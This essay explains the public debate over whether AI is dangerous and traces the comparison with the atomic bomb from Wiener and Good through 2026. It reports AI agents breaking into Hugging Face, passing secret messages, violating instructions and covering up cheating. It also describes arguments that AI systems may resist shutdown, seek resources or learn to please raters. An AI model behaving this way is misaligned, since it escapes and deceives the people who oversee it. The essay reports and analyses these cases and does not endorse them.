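# Is AI Dangerous? The Public Debate and the Comparison with the Bomb

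## What do people mean when they call AI dangerous?

The public debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a dangerous technology that calls for exceptional caution, or an ordinary one that societies can absorb much as they absorbed electricity and the internet. It mostly concerns general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many different jobs, such as drafting a letter, answering a chemistry question or writing a computer program. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

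Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task; it might search the web, write a program, run it and correct the errors. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Much of the debate compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, for example, lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To judge such a comparison, readers need to know first which harm the speaker has in mind, and then something about the bomb.

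### The kinds of harm

An accident is unintended harm from a system that works badly. AI models still make things up, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and people who rely on them tend to trust the output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a hurried doctor prescribes it, any harm to the patient is an AI accident. Agents increase the risk because they act on their own and leave people less time to step in.

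Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a blackmailer might use an image model to generate a fake nude photograph of his victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats cases like this as well documented, though there are no good figures on how common they are. The larger fears concern cyberattacks and weapons. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nobody knows exactly how much the difficulty of getting the materials would still hold novices back.

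Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is informally called p(doom). The closest real case so far is much smaller. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI realised only afterwards what had happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts that the agents secretly passed messages to each other, violated their instructions and covered up cheating. People disagree about whether this counts as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reserves the term for systems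 that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. It concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that.

People who call AI dangerous may also mean harms that are already happening, chiefly fraud, lost jobs and concentrated power. This category is defined by timing rather than by cause, as the others are, so it overlaps with them. For example, a swindler who has a chatbot write his emails is causing a present harm through misuse. Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Critics worried about concentrated power usually complain that a handful of firms will own the technology. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, warned in 2023 that companies like Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate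 the American market.

The evidence for these harms varies considerably in quality. It is robust for AI-generated media and weaknesses in software security, but consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for harms that depend on future capabilities. Generally, the more serious the harm, the more the case for expecting it depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Governments therefore risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, and waiting too long if they hold out for conclusive data.

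### Five positions

Most people who argue about AI in public hold one of five views, or some blend of them.

- AI may kill everyone, so governments must stop it or slow it down. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predict that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill every person on Earth, and add that people can still prevent its creation.
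- AI is dangerous, but people can build it with the right protections. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a statement by staff of rival AI companies, who asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI; according to a policy adviser who had talked to many of the signers, they did not want a pause.
- AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary risks. On this normal-technology view, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), AI will transform the economy over decades and people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.
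- AI is benign, and delay is the greater harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, called the spread of AI a "moral obligation", and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* records his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".
- AI does harm now, and talk of extinction distracts from it. DAIR (2023), a research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, made this complaint about an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models; Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) is a recent version from the political left.

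People who agree about the risk of catastrophe can disagree about what to do, so these views don't fit on a single scale from worried to relaxed. Andreessen and Myers West both dismiss the talk of catastrophe, yet he wants AI built faster and she wants regulators to enforce the law against the companies that build it. People who share a fear can also disagree about the remedy. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligent machines. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his view that a good outcome is possible if the whole industry changes course. It also quotes the response of Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

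The charge of distraction combines a claim about AI with a claim about politics. Whether talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from fraud and monopoly is a separate question from whether the risk of extinction is real. The camps also have more in common than their tone suggests. DAIR agreed with several recommendations in the letter it attacked, including systems that help people tell real images and text from synthetic ones.

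### One word, several dangers

Two warnings in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) show how people can call AI dangerous and mean different things. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. He fears that a superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He also thinks AI is dangerous, but his main concern is "capture and centralized control", because he expects AI to filter most of what people read and hear. The two men contradict each other about takeover, but Scher could accept everything LeCun fears about centralised control and still rank extinction above it.

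The ranking matters because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Publication looks like a protection to someone with LeCun's worry, because no company can then keep the technology to itself. But it looks like a hazard to someone who worries about misuse, because the developer cannot recall the file, and users can remove the built-in restrictions and run the model where nobody monitors them. Conversely, strict rules for frontier developers might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but some sceptics whom TVW cites fear that the rules would favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

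An article with a reassuring headline can still contain a serious warning. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) tells his readers that they should not worry about this either. His reason is that he worries more about misuse, in which some humans use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". If polled only on whether AI is dangerous, he would presumably be on the same side as Scher, but he would be on the opposite side if polled on extinction.

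Some disagreements remain even when people are clear about what they mean by "danger." In *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, Berlinski argues with a friend who expects AI to take away the livelihoods and sense of purpose of billions of people. She thinks human survival is the more urgent problem. They have different catastrophes in mind, but they also disagree about a fact. Her friend is confident that engineers can build guardrails that work, and she thinks nobody knows how to control these systems.

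### How an argument from analogy works

Since most of the harms in dispute lie in the future, people reason about them from cases they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) breaks such an argument into three steps, which lead from a known case (the source) to a new one (the target):

1. The new case resembles the known one in ways that people have already established.
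2. The known case has one more feature, which nobody has yet checked for in the new case.
3. So the new case can be expected to have that feature as well, or something close to it.

The conclusion never follows with certainty, and some arguments of this form are very weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. In 1934, by contrast, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping to find a drug against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed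 that it was an effective painkiller.

Reid had the longer list of similarities, and every item on it was true of at least some planets. But he didn't have a link between those features and life on Earth that would let him infer life on other planets. Orbiting a star and turning on an axis do not produce living things, and his list doesn't mention air or water. A drug's chemical structure, however, strongly affects what it does in the body, and the curled tail was a sign that meperidine acted on the animal as morphine does.

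In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set conditions for arguing from analogy. The shared features must be causally related to the further feature in the familiar case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the new case. The analogy fails if the causally relevant features are known to be missing from the new case. Her causal condition is arguably a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen other ways. He did not know whether it shared this property too, so he called for an experiment. A strong correlation can therefore sometimes replace a known cause, but counting similarities is never enough, because some are irrelevant to the conclusion.

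The AI debate is full of such arguments, and few of the people who make them state the link. Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen as saying that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, because it is a machine and will no more come alive "than your toaster will". AI systems and toasters are both lifeless machines, but a toaster is safe because it can only heat bread, not because it is lifeless. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has no such limit. Breakthrough Journal, which is skeptical of conscious machines, argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

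The same test applies to any nuclear analogy, meaning an argument that draws a conclusion about AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or their history. The speaker may want to show that a conclusion is probable, or only that it deserves investigation, which takes much less support. People can use "AI is like the bomb" to support many conclusions, including that AI could kill on a vast scale, that states will race to build it, and that inspectors could police it. Each conclusion needs its own link to features of the bomb, so a person can sensibly accept one and reject another.

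### The nuclear facts

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. With enough of the right material in one place, this chain reaction grows out of control in a tiny fraction of a second. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction, called fissile material, is hard to get because less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235 and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A state that wants a bomb therefore needs plants to enrich uranium, or reactors to make plutonium and plants to extract it.

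The United States built the first bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret programme of the Second World War. Its own scientists disagreed about what to do with them. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck proposed a demonstration on uninhabited ground, in the hope that international control would then head off an arms race. The government decided otherwise. On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima with the force of about 12,500 tonnes of TNT and killed roughly 75,000 people. A second bomb killed some 35,000 in Nagasaki three days later. (Estimates of both tolls vary.)

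No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though states have set off more than two thousand in tests and demonstrations. Many strategists credit deterrence, the threat that a country under attack would strike back and destroy the attacker. Others point to close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and give much of the credit to luck.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under these checks, known as safeguards, states declare what nuclear material they hold, and inspectors verify the declarations with visits, measurements, seals and cameras. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament.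 In return for this commitment and the right to civilian nuclear technology, the other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never declared them. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union.

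## How did AI come to be compared with the atomic bomb?

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the principles of the modern computer, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". The United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs by then, but Turing's prediction did not depend on them. Later writers who did mention the bomb at first treated it as a weapon that a machine might fire, or as one of the dangers that a machine might save humanity from. By 2000 writers were also using it as a precedent, in which scientists had built something terrible and could not undo it.

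### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He did military research during the Second World War, but the atomic bomb turned him against such work. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter refusing to send a researcher at an aircraft company a wartime paper that would have helped with guided missiles. He cited the experience of the atomic scientists, who he believed had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his later account of deciding to move "from a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new inventions.

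Wiener's best-known warning about learning machines began as a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its games. The simplest checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and squares commanded, each with a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also uses its past games to find weights that would have fitted its wins better than its losses, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

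Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late, because the machine works so much faster than they do. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

He thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to push the button. Such a machine could not learn from experience, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be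 sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In both the factory and the war machine, people state the goal badly and correct the machine too late. The weapons only make the mistake far more harmful. Wiener does not compare AI to the bomb here. On his account, much of the danger depends on what people connect a machine to. Many later writers repeated his point about purposes but left out the missiles.

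I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He developed the idea in the 1960s, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

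People who quote this passage usually leave out the proviso and the paper's opening line. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." On the blog Rough Type, *The last invention* places that sentence "in the shadow of the bomb". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, also thinks Good had the arms race in mind, along with pollution and war, and hoped a computer might save the world a second time.

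This is partly guesswork about his motives, but Good later tied the sentence to the Cold War. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself to go with an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat found it among Good's papers. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The nuclear age had once been his reason to hurry, but he now expected the same sort of rivalry between countries to bring about the disaster.

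### Bill Joy and the atomic scientists

In a 2000 essay for Wired, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, presented the atomic bomb as a precedent for the people who make dangerous technology. The essay dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics. All three worried him because a microbe or a robot that can copy itself may become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought computers might match the power of the human brain by about 2030.

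Joy described the Manhattan Project as driven by momentum. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists at Los Alamos, had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work went on. When some physicists suggested stopping, Oppenheimer argued against them. Joy suspected that the real reason for continuing was that the first test was so close. Afterwards Oppenheimer helped draft a plan under which countries would hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946 and failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

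Joy drew lessons from this about personal responsibility, how quickly things can move, and how a project can take on a life of its own. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. He wanted inspections to check that others kept to the agreement, and a code of conduct under which scientists would blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice.

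Joy acknowledged the differences between 1945 and his own time, nearly all of which made the new technologies harder to control. Government laboratories built the bomb for a fairly distinct military use, and nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can detect. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, using ideas that anyone could copy without having to mine or refine anything. The bomb's makers had been racing Hitler, while competition and habit drove the newer work. Joy argued that scientists and statesmen had already failed at the easier task of controlling the bomb.

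This history is persuasive evidence that a project can outlive the reason for starting it. Joy's argument needs a link between people's ambitions and their reluctance to stop, and that link is not specific to nuclear weapons. The history is much weaker evidence about whether robots or molecular machines will be able to destroy anything. Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost any product, was quite likely within 20 years, but more than 25 years later nobody has made one.

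### Children with a bomb

The best-known image for the comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans facing an intelligence explosion are like "small children playing with a bomb". A sensible child, he wrote, would put the bomb down gently, leave the room and fetch an adult. But he argued that humanity has no adult to fetch, and that with many children each holding a separate trigger, one is bound to press the button just to see what happens.

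Bostrom's image is about both the maturity of AI developers and their number. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the good sense of all the others won't prevent it. Only a handful of governments have ever had atomic bombs, and they guard them closely, so Bostrom's bomb is in one respect worse than a real one. His reasons for expecting an explosion at all come from the rest of the book, not from the image, and they build on Good's arguments.

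Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His tweet left out the argument for this ranking and spread much more widely than the book. By 2018 Musk had dropped the "potentially". At a festival in Texas, he argued for government oversight by asking why AI had no regulator if it was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

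Others used nuclear history to make milder points. At Stanford University in March 2019, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates described nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as a rare earlier case of a technology that was both promising and dangerous. His comparison doesn't imply that AI might kill everyone.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described how badly experts had predicted the bomb. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and almost at once thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that nobody should feel safe because an eminent scientist says a breakthrough is far away. He is right about that, but he chose the example with hindsight. Experts have also dismissed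 plenty of ideas that never worked, and those cases are rarely retold.

### 2023: two statements and a film

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the argument moved from books to newspaper front pages. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter that DAIR attacked. Its signers, who included Musk and Russell, wanted the halt to cover every system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. To show that societies can hold back a dangerous technology, they cited human cloning, eugenics, inherited changes to human genes and risky experiments on viruses rather than the bomb. The choice makes sense because they were arguing that restraint works, and it had failed with the bomb in 1945.

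Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he argued that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere, and that nuclear powers should be willing to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. He was treating nuclear war as the lesser evil, whereas earlier comparisons had used it to illustrate how bad AI might be.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left his job at Google in the spring so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that when people asked him how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He had stopped giving that answer. He also thought AI differed from nuclear weapons because nobody could tell whether a company or a country was working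 on it in secret.

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Gates signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

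The signers committed themselves only to a view of how much attention the risk deserves, though people often cite the sentence as an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. They did not have to agree on how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was or what anyone should do, which is probably why so many of them could sign. The list of names shows that serious concern had spread well beyond a few philosophers, but it gives no further reason for that concern.

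Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, which opened in July, linked the comparison to one man. It follows the physicist from Los Alamos to the loss of his security clearance in 1954, and it brought roughly the story that Joy had told in *Wired* to a very large audience. Nolan encouraged the parallel, saying in interviews that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". The phrase directs attention to the guilt and responsibility of inventors and away from the officials who decide how to use an invention, such as those who decided to bomb Hiroshima.

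### Executives and officials take it up

Wiener and Joy had used the atomic scientists as a warning to their own profession. After 2023, the people who compared AI with the bomb were increasingly those who built AI, sold it or wanted their country to have it first. The change was gradual. Musk was an early example, and Altman had been comparing OpenAI's ambitions with the Manhattan Project since 2019, when OpenAI was still a small laboratory that few people outside the field had heard of.

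Altman has since used the comparison for several purposes. In May 2023 he and two colleagues suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he told the podcaster Theo Von that scientists sometimes look at what they have made and ask themselves what they have done, citing the Manhattan Project as an example. Others can examine and criticise the IAEA proposal, but the podcast remark is harder to assess because Altman both expressed unease and implied that the coming product was of world-historical importance.

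Officials who compare AI to the bomb have mostly treated the bomb as an American achievement to repeat. In November 2025 the Trump administration described its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. People who share Joy's reading of the 1940s can also call AI the new Manhattan Project, but they will want the opposite of what the administration wants.

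Amodei has drawn on nuclear history more than once. In January 2026 he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was arguing for keeping a powerful technology away from a rival, not making a point about guilt or extinction. The comparison angered some in the chip trade, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also warned in a 38-page essay published that month of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people acted quickly and wisely.

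Amodei has also compared himself with Szilard, a more revealing choice than Oppenheimer because Szilard helped to start the bomb project out of fear and later tried to restrain it. After conceiving of the chain reaction, Szilard tried to keep the idea secret. But in 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb, he drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that urged President Roosevelt to support American research. In 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan, which failed. Amodei gives much the same reason for building AI: if companies like his held back, authoritarian powers might end up controlling the technology. The history gives this argument only limited support, since Germany never came close to a bomb and Szilard had no control over how the American one was used.

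### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

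Coxon implicitly ranked AI above the bomb when he claimed that no other human activity poses this level of danger. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the full text of his posts in Turkish. In his view, many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. Those at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. Similar reasoning drew physicists to Los Alamos. Coxon thought it took extraordinary confidence to accept such a race as inevitable, and he was hopeful that American companies, at least, could agree to slow down.

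Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people inside the AI companies believe, but weaker evidence of misconduct. His case fits poorly with sceptics' long-held suspicion that these companies talk up the dangers to make their products seem all-powerful. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. (The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at the company as three years, which is the total for both employers.) But he also told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about what the pressure to win would do later.

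Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not have a plan yet. His reply is hard to see as advertising. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, arguing that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future.

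Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers must slow how fast they make their models more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. He cites two recent developments. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, the process Good described. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

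His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this might be illegal without government help.
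3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

He cites banking as the precedent for resident inspectors, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He insists that pacing does not mean a halt to training. He also defends his change of mind since 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense. The models of that time, he says, were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two of research would be worth having. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but on his own argument, slowing down becomes useful only once the models are capable enough to be dangerous, which is also when the commercial reasons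 to continue are strongest.

Amodei's rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, while Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Both men had less to lose by agreeing than it seemed. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a big customer of Musk's data centres. It also reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year because of concern about safety, although his finance chief had already told staff that a sale might come in 2027 at the earliest. Musk then heavily qualified his support, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, saying he doubted that research would slow but thought companies could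 keep new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would not stop a system from escaping while its developers are still testing it, which is the case that alarmed Amodei.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he objects to Anthropic proposing the remedy, because it is winning that race and preparing to sell its own shares on the strength of a claimed market of $30 trillion. A slowdown arranged by the leading companies might protect their lead. Amodei does want governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, which partly answers the objection, though the plan still comes from a company that it would bind. By contrast, Oppenheimer and his colleagues had no financial stake in the bomb when they asked for international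 control in 1946, and were advising a government that owned it.

President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance dismissed the appeals for restraint. Vance had taken this position since February 2025, when he told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The administration has mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, and people who see AI as such a race find little of value in Joy's account of the 1940s. The argument continued within the industry despite the dismissals. Alexandr Wang gave his warning in November while working at a company that was still building advanced AI.

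## What is the argument for treating advanced AI as a dangerous technology?

Coxon and Hubinger are good evidence that some of the people who build frontier models fear them. Whether anyone else should share the fear depends on their reasons. Most people who expect AI to escape human control have roughly this argument in mind:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in most of the things that give people power over the world.
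2. Developers train systems towards goals instead of specifying them, and nobody can yet verify which goals a system ends up with.
3. Most goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.
4. Some failures are permanent.
5. So caution has to come before proof.

A person can find every step of the argument plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to each of four steps: AI will surpass people, its goals will then be wrong, it will resist correction, and the damage will be permanent. The chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who accept the argument often give fairly low probabilities of disaster and are still alarmed.

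### Machines that outdo people

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nothing stops AI at the human level, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but developers can add more computers to an AI system and copy a finished one thousands of times.

Many researchers worry about the route Good described, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that systems might one day improve themselves repeatedly,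 but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see new models first, but their employers raise money on the promise of rapid progress, so it is hard to know which group to trust.

Critics of this premise point out that research has bottlenecks. Researchers work towards vague goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%, which rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers at projects lasting a month. The objection therefore gives some reason to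 doubt a sudden leap, but much less reason to doubt the premise itself, which would still hold if AI overtook people slowly.

Forecasts of when this will happen have moved closer. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in the newest round, from December 2024. But when they were asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. The two events sound almost identical, yet the gap between the answers is about three times as large as the shift since 2016. Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters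 Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037.

People who think such forecasts are too short sometimes say that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. The usual reply is the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which Russell told as a warning against trusting eminent sceptics. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) dates Szilard's idea of the chain reaction to a walk on 12 September 1933.

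The story's defenders usually leave out that Szilard knew of no element that would sustain his chain reaction. News of nuclear fission reached American physicists only in 1939. The first bomb exploded almost 12 years after the walk, and then only because a government at war paid for it. Rutherford was wrong to dismiss the idea, though he was right that nobody at the time could make it work. His mistake shows that not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that it is far away, but it doesn't show that it is near.

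### Goals that nobody wrote down

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and another programmer can read them to find a mistake. Developers of a frontier model choose the data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of weights until the model's output scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something rather than building it. The developers can look at every weight and still not know what the system will do in a new situation.

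Their book uses human evolution to illustrate the problem. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, so people evolved a taste for sweetness. Then people invented sucralose, which is intensely sweet and supplies almost no energy. For most of history the taste had led people to energy-rich food, and nobody could have told from watching them eat that they would seek sweetness without the energy once they could make their own foods. In the same way, developers who reward a model for answers that human raters like may get a model that tries to be right or one that tries to please, since both would score well in training.

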